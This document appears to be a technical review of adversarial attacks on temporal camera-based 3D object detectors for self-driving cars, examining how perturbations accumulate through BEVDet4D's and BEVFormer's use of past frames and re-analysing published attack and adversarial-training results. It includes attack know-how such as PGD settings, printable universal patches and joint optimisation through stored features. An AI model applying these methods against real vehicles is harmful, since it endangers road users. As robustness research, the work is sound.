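# Accumulation of adversarial error over video frames in temporal 3D object detectors

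## How BEVDet4D and BEVFormer use past frames, and what it means to attack them

A camera-based 3D object detector is a neural network that takes images from the cameras around a car and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, velocity and class, such as car or pedestrian. Many of these detectors are temporal, meaning that they combine the current images with features computed from earlier ones. They do this because images from a single moment contain little information about how fast a cyclist is moving, and almost none about a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a van.

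An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, computed to make a network fail. In a temporal detector, it can affect a detection through the current image and, if it was also in view a moment ago, through the history. The history is the past images or stored features that the detector uses for its current prediction. Error accumulation is the part of the current error that comes from perturbed history, on top of the error that the current frame causes. Whether that part grows, levels off or shrinks depends first on what the detector stores and for how long. BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, which two research groups published independently in March 2022, differ on this point.

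### From six images to a list of boxes

Cameras record the world in perspective, but a car has to plan its path on the ground. BEVDet4D and BEVFormer therefore convert their image features into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a grid of learned features laid out on the ground plane around the car. This conversion is difficult because a pixel gives the direction to an object but not its distance.

BEVDet4D inherits its way round this from Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. For every location in an image's feature map, the network predicts two things: a context vector **c**, which encodes what is visible there, and a probability distribution α over a list of possible depths (in the original work, from 4 to 45 metres in steps of one metre). The feature that the network places at depth *d* along the ray is then

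$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}.$$

If the depth estimate is confident, almost the whole vector is placed at one distance; otherwise it is spread along the ray. The network uses the camera's calibration to position each of these points in 3D, then adds up the vectors in the vertical column above each grid cell. A perturbation can do damage by changing **c**, which alters what seems to be in a cell, or by changing α, which makes the object seem nearer or farther without altering what it looks like.

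*BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a detector around this step. An image-view encoder extracts features from each image, the lift-and-pool step (which the paper calls the view transformer) turns them into the BEV grid, a second encoder processes the grid, and a detection head taken from the LiDAR detector CenterPoint predicts boxes from the result. The grid extends 51.2 metres in each direction and has 128 by 128 cells, each 0.8 metres wide. BEVDet processes each frame without using any earlier ones.

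### How nuScenes scores the boxes

Most experiments on these detectors use *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, a LiDAR and five radars. The cameras run at 12 Hz, but annotators labelled only two moments per second, called keyframes. The validation split has 150 scenes and 6,019 keyframes, or about 40 per scene, and is still in use, for example in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

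The basic score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance, measured on the ground plane, of the centre of a real object of the same class. For each class, average precision is the normalised area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found), leaving out the region where either is below 10%. mAP averages this over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over ten classes. It therefore measures whether the detector finds objects in roughly the right place, and a box with the wrong size, heading or speed can still count as correct.

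The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds those other qualities. For boxes that match a real object within 2 metres, the evaluation computes five errors: translation in metres, scale (one minus the overlap after alignment), orientation in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attribute (one minus the accuracy on labels such as sitting or standing). With mTP standing for each of the five errors averaged over the classes,

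$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{\mathrm{mTP}}\big(1-\min(1,\mathrm{mTP})\big)\Big].$$

This formula can understate the damage from an attack in two ways. First, it caps each error at 1, so a velocity error of ten metres per second lowers the score no more than an error of one. Second, the five error terms describe only the boxes that still match an object, and these can still raise the score of a detector that misses almost everything. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of this with PETR, another camera-based detector. Under one strong attack, its mAP fell to 0.009 while its NDS was 0.088, almost all of it from the few boxes that still matched, so an NDS of 0.1 under attack is close to total failure.

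### BEVDet4D: a window of two frames

Huang and Huang (2022), in *BEVDet4D*, kept the four modules of BEVDet and added a second grid. For each frame the detector goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the six current images and lifts them into a BEV grid, as BEVDet does.
2. It fetches the grid that the view transformer produced for the previous frame and realigns it with the car's current position.
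3. A small extra encoder, two residual units long, refines the two grids before they meet, because the raw output of the view transformer is sparse and coarse.
4. It concatenates the grids, so that each cell holds the current features next to the old ones.
5. The BEV encoder processes the combined grid, and the head outputs boxes.

The alignment in step 2 deserves a closer look. Between two frames the car drives on, and the grid moves with it, so a parked van ends up in a different cell although it has not moved. Let **P** be a position in the car's current coordinates and **T** the transformation that converts it into the car's coordinates one frame earlier. The aligned old grid is

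$$F'_{t-1}(\mathbf{P}) = F_{t-1}(\mathbf{T}\,\mathbf{P}),$$

with interpolation where **TP** falls between cells. After this, stationary things line up across the two grids and any remaining displacement is real motion. The network learns to predict that displacement, rather than the velocity itself.

In Huang and Huang's ablations, concatenating the two grids without alignment gave worse results than using no history. NDS fell from 0.392 to 0.376, and velocity error rose from 0.91 to 1.54 metres per second. Aligning the grids for translation and using the displacement target reduced velocity error to 0.48 metres per second. The unaligned result shows that, even without an attacker, a history that disagrees with the present can make a detector less accurate when its current image is good.

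The interval between the current and "previous" frames is a design choice. In the final version of BEVDet4D, Huang and Huang drew the older frame from the unlabelled camera images at random intervals during training, and found that the best interval at test time was about 15 camera images, or 1.25 seconds. This is longer than the benchmark's original rules allowed, since Caesar and colleagues had limited the detection task to sensor data from the last half second.

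Error accumulation depends on which features the detector stores in step 2. It stores the output of the view transformer from before the concatenation, so the stored grid for frame 4 depends only on the images of frame 4. At frame 5, the detector fuses this grid with the new one and predicts its boxes, but it does not store the fused result. This is fixed-window fusion, which is temporal fusion (combining features from earlier frames with those of the current frame before detecting objects) over a set number of past frames, here one, with no influence from older frames.

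If Huang and Huang had stored the fused grid instead, the same network would have carried traces of every earlier frame. They tested other places for the fusion to compare accuracy. Fusing after the extra encoder gave an NDS of 0.453, and fusing only after the main BEV encoder gave 0.394, hardly better than the single-frame baseline. They conclude that the BEV encoder has to come after the fusion because it compares the two grids and resists misleading positions in the older one. Under attack, that encoder is also the only protection against a corrupted old grid affecting the boxes, and its training data contained no deliberately corrupted grids.

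### BEVFormer: a memory that feeds itself

*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the grid instead of the pixels. It has a learned vector, called a BEV query, for each cell of a 200 by 200 grid, where each cell is about half a metre wide. The queries start with no information about the scene, and six encoder layers add it, each using the same two attention steps.

The first of these is temporal self-attention. The detector takes the BEV features B<sub>t−1</sub> that it saved at the previous frame and aligns them with the car's new position, much as BEVDet4D does, to give B′<sub>t−1</sub>. The query Q<sub>p</sub> at cell *p* then collects information both from the current queries Q and from the aligned history:

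$$\mathrm{TSA}(Q_p) = \sum_{V \in \{Q,\;B'_{t-1}\}} \mathrm{DeformAttn}(Q_p,\,p,\,V).$$

DeformAttn is deformable attention, which samples a few points near *p* rather than comparing a query with the entire grid. It sums the features at those points with learned weights, and this lets the layer follow an object that has moved a few cells since the last frame. A corrupted history supplies bad features to this layer. It can also shift the sampling points, because the network predicts them from both the queries and the history.

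Spatial cross-attention then brings in the current images. It extends each cell into a vertical pillar with four reference points at heights between −5 and 3 metres. The detector projects these points into the cameras, samples image features around the projected points, and averages over the cameras that have the point in view. This step does not estimate depth explicitly. Six such layers, interleaved with ordinary feed-forward layers, produce B<sub>t</sub>, and a detection head uses it to predict the boxes and their velocities.

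The detector then saves the fused features B<sub>t</sub>, which already include the history, for the next frame. Li and colleagues compare them to the hidden state of a recurrent neural network. In this kind of recurrent fusion, each frame's fused result feeds into the next, so an old frame can still influence later ones long after its images are gone. The same B<sub>t−1</sub> also enters all six layers, so the history can affect the result at six points in each frame.

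For each example used to train BEVFormer, Li and colleagues drew three earlier frames at random from the preceding two seconds, ran them through the network in chronological order to build B<sub>t−3</sub>, B<sub>t−2</sub> and B<sub>t−1</sub>, and computed the loss only on the boxes of frame *t*. No gradients flowed through the earlier frames. At test time, the detector processes a scene in chronological order and passes its features from each frame to the next. The memory is empty only at the first frame of each sequence, where the detector uses a second copy of the queries in place of the missing history. Huang and Huang describe BEVFormer as a detector that fuses four frames, which is correct for training, but on a nuScenes scene the chain can run to about 40 keyframes. Li and colleagues describe no reset other than the one at scene boundaries, which a real road does not have.

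This mismatch between training and use could affect how errors accumulate. The loss was not backpropagated through the stored features, so the network was not directly trained to store features that help with later frames or to remove errors before passing them on. It may have learned to do both anyway, because the same weights process every frame and because a history that conflicts with the current images is sometimes wrong even on clean data. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy stopped improving beyond four training frames (NDS was 0.517 with both four and five), but this result concerns training and is not evidence that the memory fades after four frames in use.

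Past frames improve detection on clean data. Adding them to BEVFormer raised mAP on the validation set from 0.375 to 0.416 and NDS from 0.448 to 0.517, and cut the velocity error from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second. Recall for objects that were at most 40% visible rose by more than six percentage points. When the published errors are put into the NDS formula, better velocity estimates account for about three fifths of BEVFormer's gain in NDS and about two thirds of the gain for the small version of BEVDet4D. The detectors therefore rely on past frames most for estimating velocity and finding hidden objects, so corrupting those frames can do the most damage to these two abilities. mAP reflects missed hidden objects but not velocity errors.

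### Which frames can reach frame 5

Take five consecutive frames, with images x₁ to x₅ and no history before the first. Let *G* be the path from images to BEV grid in BEVDet4D, *D* everything after it, and *A* the alignment step. The boxes at frame 5 are

$$\text{boxes}_5 = D\big(G(x_5),\;A\,G(x_4)\big),$$

and x₁, x₂ and x₃ do not occur in the expression. In BEVFormer, with *F* for the whole encoder, the features behind the boxes are

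$$B_5 = F(x_5,\,A B_4),\quad B_4 = F(x_4,\,A B_3),\quad \dots,\quad B_1 = F(x_1),$$

and unrolling the chain brings in all five frames.

| Frames under attack | Effect on BEVDet4D at frame 5 | Effect on BEVFormer at frame 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 1 to 3, then clean | None | Possible, through B₄ |
| 4 only | Through the stored grid | Through B₄ |
| 5 only | Through the current images | Through the current images |
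| 1 to 5 | Same as attacking 4 and 5 | Through the current images and through a B₄ that frames 1 to 4 have all shaped |

As the table shows, BEVDet4D's exposure reaches its maximum at the second attacked frame. Two frames after the last attacked frame, its output is exactly what it would have been without the attack. A detector with a longer fixed window would also reach a maximum and recover fully, but both would take more frames.

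For BEVFormer the table says merely what is possible. A deliberately crude model makes the range of outcomes visible. Suppose each attacked frame adds an error *e* to the features and a fraction *r* of the previous error survives each update:

$$E_t = e + r\,E_{t-1}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad E_t \to \frac{e}{1-r}\quad\text{for } r<1.$$

With *r* = 0.5, the error at frame 5 is 1.94*e*, already close to its limit of 2*e*. With *r* = 0.9, it is 4.1*e* and the limit is 10*e*. With *r* at 1 or above, the error grows without limit. In a real network, *r* varies with the position in the grid and the content of the images, and errors can cancel as well as add. The architecture of recurrent fusion allows old errors to persist, but whether they accumulate depends on the trained weights and has to be measured.

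The detector also loses a little of its history as the car drives, because the aligned features shift backwards across the grid and drop off the edge. At 50 km/h, a fixed spot on the car's route crosses the roughly 100 metres of grid in about seven seconds. In slow traffic, or for a car travelling alongside, the same region can stay on the grid for a whole scene.

### The attacks

An attack needs a limit on what the attacker may change, because otherwise the attacker could replace the whole image. For attacks on pixels, the usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may differ from the original. In other words, the L<sub>∞</sub> norm of the perturbation is at most ε. These attacks are normally white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients.

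The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xie and colleagues adapted to 3D detectors from earlier work on image classifiers. It starts from random noise and repeats one update, in which **I** is the image, **r**<sub>i</sub> the perturbation after *i* steps, and *L* a loss that measures how wrong the detector is:

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\mathbf{r}_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{r}_i} L)\big).$$

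The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that increases the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same small step α (distinct from the depth distribution α above). The projection then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Xie and colleagues used two losses. One is the cross-entropy on the object's class, and raising it makes the detector mislabel objects or give them lower confidence scores. The other adds up the errors in position, orientation and velocity.

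The attacks used a budget ε of 5 and a step size α of 0.1, and ran for between 1 and 50 steps. Ignoring the random start, a pixel can reach the edge of the budget only at step 50, and only if it moves in the same direction at every step. The number of steps therefore effectively determines the attack's strength, and a ten-step attack is much weaker than the nominal budget suggests.

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside a small area by any amount but can't change the rest of the image, as with a printed sticker. Xie and colleagues centred the patch on the target object and scaled it with the object's size in the image, up to a factor of 0.4. A patch could in principle be placed on a real street, whereas pixel perturbations would require altering the camera's output while the car is driving.

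In both of these cases the attacker computes a new pattern for each image. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation or patch optimised to work on many frames or objects. Xie and colleagues optimised a universal patch of 100 by 100 pixels over a set of training images to make the detector label cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. They then pasted it into scenes and tested it on detectors that had not been used in the optimisation. They compared it with a random pattern of the same size, because any square in the middle of an object hides part of it. Universality matters more for video than for single images. A roadside object cannot change its surface every half second to suit the next frame, so an attacker outside the car needs one pattern that keeps corrupting the detector's history as distance and angle change.

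A single-frame attack perturbs only the current frame and leaves the history clean. A continuous attack perturbs every frame in a sequence, including the history. Xie and colleagues used a continuous attack against BEVFormer and a single-frame attack against BEVDet4D, and found that clean history weakened the attack while perturbed history seemed to strengthen it. Because the two tests differed in both detector and attack timing, their scores alone are not enough to determine which design is more robust.

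Continuous attacks also differ in what they optimise. An attacker who runs PGD afresh on each frame maximises only that frame's error, and any harm to later frames is incidental. An attacker can instead optimise the whole sequence together, passing gradients back through the stored features so that the perturbation at frame 1 increases the error at frame 5. Li and colleagues turned those gradients off when training BEVFormer, but an attacker with the weights can turn them back on, although this takes more memory and computing time. Joint optimisation would extend a perturbation's reach by at most one frame in BEVDet4D, but could extend it over the whole scene in BEVFormer. An experiment that optimises each frame separately may therefore understate how much error can accumulate in a recurrent memory.

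## Perturbing only part of the input sequence: the 2022 study of temporal feature networks

Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of how much damage reaches a detection through past frames, using a simpler detector than BEVDet4D or BEVFormer. In their workshop paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, they asked whether temporal history is in itself a defence against adversarial attacks. It might be, because an attacker who corrupts only the current image leaves several clean ones that still show the object. But every extra frame also gives the attacker more input to change. The researchers describe their work as the first on attacks and defences for this type of network.

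### A detector that fuses four images

*Temporal Feature Networks for CNN based Object Detection* (Weber, Wald and Zöllner, 2021) introduced the network that the 2022 study attacks; Weber and Zöllner also worked on the attack study. The network takes four consecutive images from one camera and predicts two-dimensional boxes on the last one. A small convolutional network, the stem, first processes each image separately, using the same weights for all four. The detector stacks the four feature maps along a time axis and processes them with three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters extend over neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. Further blocks reduce the time axis from four to two and then to one, and a detection layer predicts the boxes from the remaining map.

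Weber and colleagues call this late slow fusion, because the time axis shrinks gradually and mostly in the later layers. It worked better than shrinking the axis early. The attack study later adopted one of the types of fusion block they tested. In their final comparison on KITTI, an older German driving dataset, the version with that block scored 2.3 to 3.2 points higher in average precision than the same network without temporal filters.

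Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained their own versions on KITTI and on nuScenes, with a stated interval of 500 milliseconds between frames, so the window reached back 1.5 seconds. Some versions detected only cars, and others also detected pedestrians. The scores below are average precision for cars unless stated otherwise. They depend on how well a predicted box overlaps the real one in the image, so they are not comparable with the nuScenes mAP of a BEV detector, which depends on distance along the ground.

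### Noise over the whole image, and a patch

Both attacks were white-box and universal, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues made them with a modified form of PGD. They added a single mask to every input and updated only the mask, over 100 passes through the training data. They used the actual gradient values with the Adam optimiser instead of the usual sign of the gradient, so the pixels that most influence the prediction can change faster than the rest.

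The first attack spread noise over the whole image and changed each pixel by at most 5 or 10 brightness levels out of 255. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues maximised the detector's loss, the noise produced detections of objects that did not exist but left detections of the real ones largely intact. So they instead trained the noise to make the output as close as possible to the output for an empty scene, which made the real objects disappear from the detections.

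The second attack used an optimised patch of 71 by 71 pixels, about 1% of the image, and kept the plain goal of maximising the loss. The patch suppressed real detections and often caused the detector to find a car or a pedestrian inside it. Average precision varied by only a few points across 33 patch positions. The paper suggests that an attacker could print such a patch. However, a patch that stays at the same pixels is closer to a sticker on the lens than to a roadside object, which moves and grows from frame to frame as a car approaches it, and the paper describes no test of a patch that does this.

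Both attacks worked when applied to all four frames. On the KITTI car detector, the patch cut average precision from 74.8% to 13.6%, the weaker noise cut it to 34.7%, and the stronger noise cut it to 2.1%. The nuScenes car detector fell from 73.2% to 6.2% with the patch, 9.0% with the weaker noise, and 0.15% with the stronger noise. The nuScenes model for cars and pedestrians started at only 27.6% mAP and fell below 1% in every case.

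Earlier frames clearly do not protect the detector when the attacker has perturbed them too. These results cannot show whether temporal fusion makes a detector easier or harder to attack than a single-image one, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not attack a non-temporal version for comparison.

### Attacking some of the frames

Pavlitskaya and colleagues state in the abstract that attacking "even a portion of a temporal input suffices to fool the network". Their evidence comes from one model, the KITTI car detector, and one attack, the stronger noise. They perturbed some of the four frames and left the others clean. In one version, they took noise already optimised for all four frames and applied it to only some of them. In the other, they optimised new noise for only the attacked frames.

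They report that attacking the oldest frame alone did the least harm and that a single perturbed frame caused a larger error the later it came in the sequence. The table below matches their scores to this ranking, so which score belongs to each of the three later single frames is an inference.

| Frames perturbed | Noise made for all four frames | Noise made for the attacked frames |
|---|---|---|
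| None | 74.82% | 74.82% |
| Oldest only | 70.68% | 58.46% |
| Second only (inferred) | 67.02% | 45.43% |
| Third only (inferred) | 53.14% | 36.21% |
| Current only (inferred) | 23.91% | 5.77% |
| All four | 2.08% | 2.08% |

Perturbing one frame in four can be enough to harm detection, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which frame it is. Noise added only to the oldest image lowered the detector's score by 16 points. Noise added to the image just before the current one roughly halved average precision. In both cases the current image was clean, so the damage came entirely through the earlier frames. Noise in the current image alone removed more than nine tenths of the original score.

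Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that the frames immediately before the current one have the greater impact. They also remark that perturbing a later single frame does more damage, so they probably mean that recent past frames matter more than older ones, not that past frames matter more than the current one. The detector learned to draw boxes on the current frame, so it is unsurprising that it relies on that frame most.

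In the first column, perturbing only the current frame leaves 23.9% and perturbing all four leaves 2.1%, so the clean past frames appear to preserve about 22 points. But that noise was optimised for all four frames together and is weaker when applied to only one. In the second column, where the noise is made for the current frame alone, the benefit of clean history shrinks to less than 4 points. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from using four-frame noise on a single frame. Anyone testing history as a defence has to let the attacker optimise against the clean history too.

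The same two differences roughly measure error accumulation, but the noise was too strong for them to show whether the frames' errors reinforce one another. With new noise for the current frame, average precision was already down to 5.8%, so perturbing the other frames could lower it by at most another 5.8 points. The weaker noise, which left average precision at 34.7% with all four frames perturbed, would have been better for testing this, but the partial attacks used only the stronger noise.

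*ATLAS* (2026), a later benchmark of attacks on LiDAR perception, tested four temporal detectors with a four-frame window, using spoofed sensor data to make objects disappear. The attack succeeded in about 47% of cases when only the current frame was spoofed and in about 90% when all four were. When the current frame was clean again but the three past frames were still spoofed, success fell to about 15%. As in the 2022 study, the current frame mattered most. But 90% is well above the sum of 47% and 15%, so corrupted past frames did much more harm in these detectors when the current frame was corrupted too. These findings do not fill the gap in the camera results, because the sensor and form of attack differ, but they show that it is risky to judge the contribution of past frames by corrupting them alone.

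Pavlitskaya and colleagues also varied the length of the window. On nuScenes, the car detector scored 73.2% on clean data with four frames, 63.1% with three and 52.2% with two. They conclude that a longer window improves both robustness and accuracy. The clean scores support the claim about accuracy, but they give no scores under attack to support the one about robustness. They also report that the attack became weaker as the window got shorter, which seems to suggest that shorter windows are more robust. Even the four-frame model kept only 0.15% under the stronger noise.

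### Training on perturbed sequences

Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to the training data so that the network learns to answer correctly despite the perturbations. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used five steps of PGD to compute a new perturbation for each training sequence and applied it to all four images. They relied on an earlier finding that training against such input-specific perturbations also protects against universal ones. The PGD steps made training take five times as long.

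They then computed new universal attacks against the hardened models. This is a fairer test than reusing an old perturbation, which might fail only because the weights have changed. The table gives average precision for the car detectors.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Patch | Weaker noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary | 74.82% | 13.62% | 34.73% | 2.08% |
| KITTI, with patches | 66.47% | 52.18% | 24.46% | 23.07% |
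| KITTI, with weaker noise | 62.77% | 42.82% | 61.52% | 61.75% |
| nuScenes, ordinary | 73.20% | 6.20% | 9.03% | 0.15% |
| nuScenes, with patches | 74.04% | 61.89% | 27.71% | 27.65% |
| nuScenes, with weaker noise | 72.24% | 3.51% | 71.85% | 68.19% |

Training with noise greatly improved detection under the kind of attack used in training. On nuScenes, it raised average precision under the stronger noise from almost zero to 68% and lowered it on clean data by one point. Clean accuracy fell more on KITTI, by 12 points after training with the weaker noise and nearly 22 after training with the stronger. The paper calls the KITTI loss small, which understates it. The difference between the datasets may be partly due to the number of training sequences, which was only 3,689 for KITTI compared with 52,060 for nuScenes.

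Training against one kind of attack did not reliably protect against the other. The nuScenes car detector trained with noise did slightly worse against a patch than the undefended model, and the KITTI detector trained with patches did worse against weak noise. A method that needs less computation, replacing the five steps with a single step from a random start, failed on the nuScenes model for cars and pedestrians, where mAP under the weaker noise was 0.24%, compared with 0.74% for the undefended model.

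Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tested the hardened models against perturbations optimised for 1,000 steps on a single example sequence. Whole-image noise made this way suppressed every detection, but the hardened model still found several cars when the perturbation was a patch. The defence therefore protects against universal perturbations, which have to work on any sequence, but not against whole-image noise fitted to the exact frames. They argue that universal attacks are more feasible in real life, which is reasonable for an attacker outside the car.

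### From image features to a BEV grid

The fixed window is the part of this detector's design that carries over most directly to temporal 3D detectors. Like BEVDet4D, the detector fuses a fixed window of frames, but it stores no features and computes each prediction afresh from four images. The 2022 scores therefore don't measure whether errors build up in a recurrent memory such as BEVFormer's. Testing that requires following the stored features through their updates, as *AdvMTO* (2026) does for an adversarial object.

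The temporal feature network fuses its frames in the image plane, and neither of the two papers describes correcting for the car's own movement. Noise at a fixed position in the image therefore enters all four feature maps at the same place, where the filters over time can combine it directly. BEVDet4D and BEVFormer shift the old grid to match the car's new position before fusing. When the car is moving, the traces of a pattern fixed to the camera should then land in different cells from one frame to the next, while those of a pattern on a parked van should line up. If so, the image-plane results may overstate how well camera-fixed noise accumulates in a BEV detector and provide little evidence about a patch on a stationary object.

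Two-dimensional boxes also have no distance, heading or velocity. An attack that made the estimated speed of cars wrong without moving them in the image would not have affected these scores, even though velocity is the estimate that past frames improve most in BEV detectors.

The adversarial training would be harder than the attacks to transfer to BEV detectors. Weber and colleagues' network has only about 5 million parameters and processes one camera, yet five PGD steps made training take five times as long. A BEV detector processes six cameras, and a recurrent one would also need training examples whose stored features come from perturbed frames, possibly many more than four.

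## Attacking one frame or every frame in BEVFormer and BEVDet4D

The claim that adversarial errors accumulate over frames in a BEV detector comes from a study by Xie and colleagues, posted as a preprint in January 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* a year later. Most of the study concerns other design choices, such as whether a detector estimates depth explicitly, but one part examines how using past frames affects a detector under attack. Xie and colleagues found that clean past frames weaken an attack on a single frame. They also write that errors "can accumulate under continuous adversarial input over multiple frames", but their evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests.

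### Which frames the attack perturbed

Xie and colleagues used the continuous attack only on BEVFormer. They used the single-frame attack on BEVDet4D and one other detector, BEVDepth4D. BEVDepth4D builds on BEVDepth, a detector related to BEVDet that uses LiDAR measurements during training to learn to estimate depth. Like BEVDet4D, BEVDepth4D adds one recent frame to the current one.

| Detector | Only the current frame perturbed | Every frame perturbed |
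|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Feature error at one frame, no detection scores | Feature error at six frames, and detection scores |
| BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D | Detection scores | Not tested |

The study therefore did not test accumulation in BEVDet4D. It also did not measure detection scores for any one detector under both timings, the comparison that would most directly show how much damage comes from perturbed history. For BEVFormer, two indirect substitutes are the error in its stored features and its detection scores with and without history.

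### The error in BEVFormer's stored features

Xie and colleagues measured the feature error by running the detector on clean frames only, on frames that were all perturbed, and on clean frames followed by a single perturbed one. They treated the BEV features from the clean run as correct and calculated how far the features from the other two runs departed from them.

| Attack | Frame 1 | Frame 3 | Frame 5 | Frame 7 | Frame 9 | Frame 11 |
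|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Frame 11 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Under the continuous attack, the error more than doubles between frame 1, which has no history, and frame 3. It then stops rising. The five values from frame 3 onwards average 0.25, and the last is the lowest. If errors accumulated here, they did so only within the first two updates.

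Only frame 11 allows a direct comparison between clean and perturbed history. The error there is 0.22 with perturbed history and 0.16 with clean history, so the accumulated part is about 0.06, or roughly a quarter of the total. This difference is weak evidence of accumulation because the errors at the two frames without perturbed history, frame 1 of the continuous attack and frame 11 of the single attack, already differ by 0.05. PGD also computes a new perturbation for each run, so the current frame's contribution may differ between the two runs.

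Xie and colleagues do not state which error measure they used, how strong the attack was, or how many sequences they averaged over, all of which a reader would need to judge these values. The experiment is also short. If the frames are nuScenes keyframes, frame 11 comes five seconds after frame 1, while a scene contains about 40 keyframes. A slow drift over a whole scene would be hard to see in six values that fluctuate by 0.05.

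### Why the error can rise and then level off

The crude model of a recurrent memory, in which a fraction *r* of the old error survives each update, gives a curve of this shape. Applying it here is an illustration and not a result from Xie and colleagues, who fitted no model to their values. If each perturbed frame adds an error *d* and the features start with none, the error at frame *t* is

$$e(t) = d + r\,e(t-1) = d\,\frac{1-r^t}{1-r},$$

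with the limit *d*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. The single attack at frame 11 suggests *d* = 0.16. With *r* = 0.36, the limit is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, the average of the measured values from frame 3 onwards. The first five values of the recursion are 0.160, 0.218, 0.238, 0.246 and 0.248, so the error reaches 95% of its limit by the third frame. Each new frame adds as much error as before, but the memory now loses nearly as much at each update as it gains.

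The value *r* = 0.36 was chosen to match the limit, and other readings of the same table give different values. Taking *d* = 0.11 from frame 1 requires *r* = 0.56 to reach the same limit. Dividing the extra 0.06 at frame 11 by a previous error of about 0.25 gives *r* = 0.24. All three values are well below 1, and the measurements support little beyond that.

Under the recursion, the error shrinks by the factor *r* at each clean frame after the attack ends, because *d* = 0. Starting from 0.25, it would fall to 0.09 and then 0.03 with *r* = 0.36, or to 0.14 and then 0.08 with *r* = 0.56. Xie and colleagues did not follow the perturbed frames with clean ones, so their data can't be used to test this. Such a test would separate the effect of the memory from that of the current images better than a continuous attack can, since any error left in the features would have come from earlier frames.

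The value of *r* depends on how much the detector relies on its stored features. It should be low for a car in plain view, because the new images supply information about that part of the grid. It may come close to 1 behind a parked van, where the cameras' view is blocked and the detector has only its stored features. It could exceed 1 if an update amplified the error. In BEVFormer, for example, corrupted stored features could make temporal self-attention sample the wrong cells, and the detector would then store an even worse result.

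With *d* = 0.16 and *r* = 1, the error at frame 11 would be 1.76, and with *r* = 1.1 it would be about 3. The measured 0.22 rules out such growth for the grid as a whole, at least over these frames. But old errors could persist for much longer in a few regions without noticeably changing a single value for all 40,000 cells, and a hidden pedestrian may be in one of those regions.

The attack itself may also partly explain the levelling off. In their pixel attacks, Xie and colleagues stopped iterating once no prediction matched a real object. A detector with a corrupted history is likely to reach that point in fewer steps, so later frames may have received weaker perturbations than earlier ones. In the recursion, *d* would then shrink as the history got worse, and the error would level off even if the memory retained most of it. Xie and colleagues do not specify whether they used this stopping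 rule in the feature experiment.

These values measure feature error, but detection loss is what matters on the road. Most of the grid contains no objects, so errors spread over empty ground may leave every box intact, while a much smaller error in the few cells around a cyclist can make the detection disappear. Once the detector has missed an object, more feature error cannot increase the detection loss for that object. It is therefore unknown how many detections, if any, BEVFormer lost because of the extra 0.06 at frame 11.

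### Detection scores with and without history

The detection scores are less direct evidence about accumulation, but they measure the output a car would use. Xie and colleagues averaged the scores across pixel and patch attacks of several strengths. The attacks targeted either the objects' class or their position, orientation and velocity.

| Detector | Frames perturbed | Clean NDS | Attacked NDS | Attacked mAP |
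|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base, no history | Current | 0.4128 | 0.1585 | 0.0833 |
| BEVFormer-Base, with history | Every frame | 0.5176 | 0.1445 | 0.0846 |
| BEVFormer-Small, no history | Current | 0.2623 | 0.1315 | 0.0567 |
| BEVFormer-Small, with history | Every frame | 0.4786 | 0.1593 | 0.1007 |
| BEVDet-R50 | Current | 0.3770 | 0.1069 | 0.0634 |
| BEVDet4D-R50 | Current, clean history | 0.4570 | 0.1586 | 0.0770 |
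| BEVDepth-R50 | Current | 0.4057 | 0.1493 | 0.0923 |
| BEVDepth4D-R50 | Current, clean history | 0.4844 | 0.2144 | 0.1211 |

Xie and colleagues cite the larger BEVFormer as evidence of accumulation. Its NDS under attack is 0.1445 with history and 0.1585 without. The smaller BEVFormer, which they do not discuss at this point, scores higher with history (0.1593) than without (0.1315). If perturbed history were generally worse for detectors than no history, both sizes should have scored lower with it.

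Even for BEVFormer-Base the evidence is weak. Its mAP under attack is marginally higher with history than without, so the detector did not get worse at finding objects. The whole difference in NDS comes from the error terms, which describe only the few boxes that still match a real object. The result also varies with the type of attack:

| Attack on BEVFormer-Base | NDS without history | NDS with history | mAP without history | mAP with history |
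|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, against class | 0.1562 | 0.1328 | 0.0621 | 0.0555 |
| Pixels, against position, orientation and velocity | 0.1390 | 0.1312 | 0.0892 | 0.1017 |
| Patch, against class | 0.1775 | 0.1689 | 0.0713 | 0.0766 |
| Patch, against position, orientation and velocity | 0.1910 | 0.1910 | 0.1560 | 0.1559 |

History is associated with a clear drop in both scores only under the pixel attack against class. It makes no difference under the patch attack against position. The smaller model has a higher mAP with history under all four attacks.

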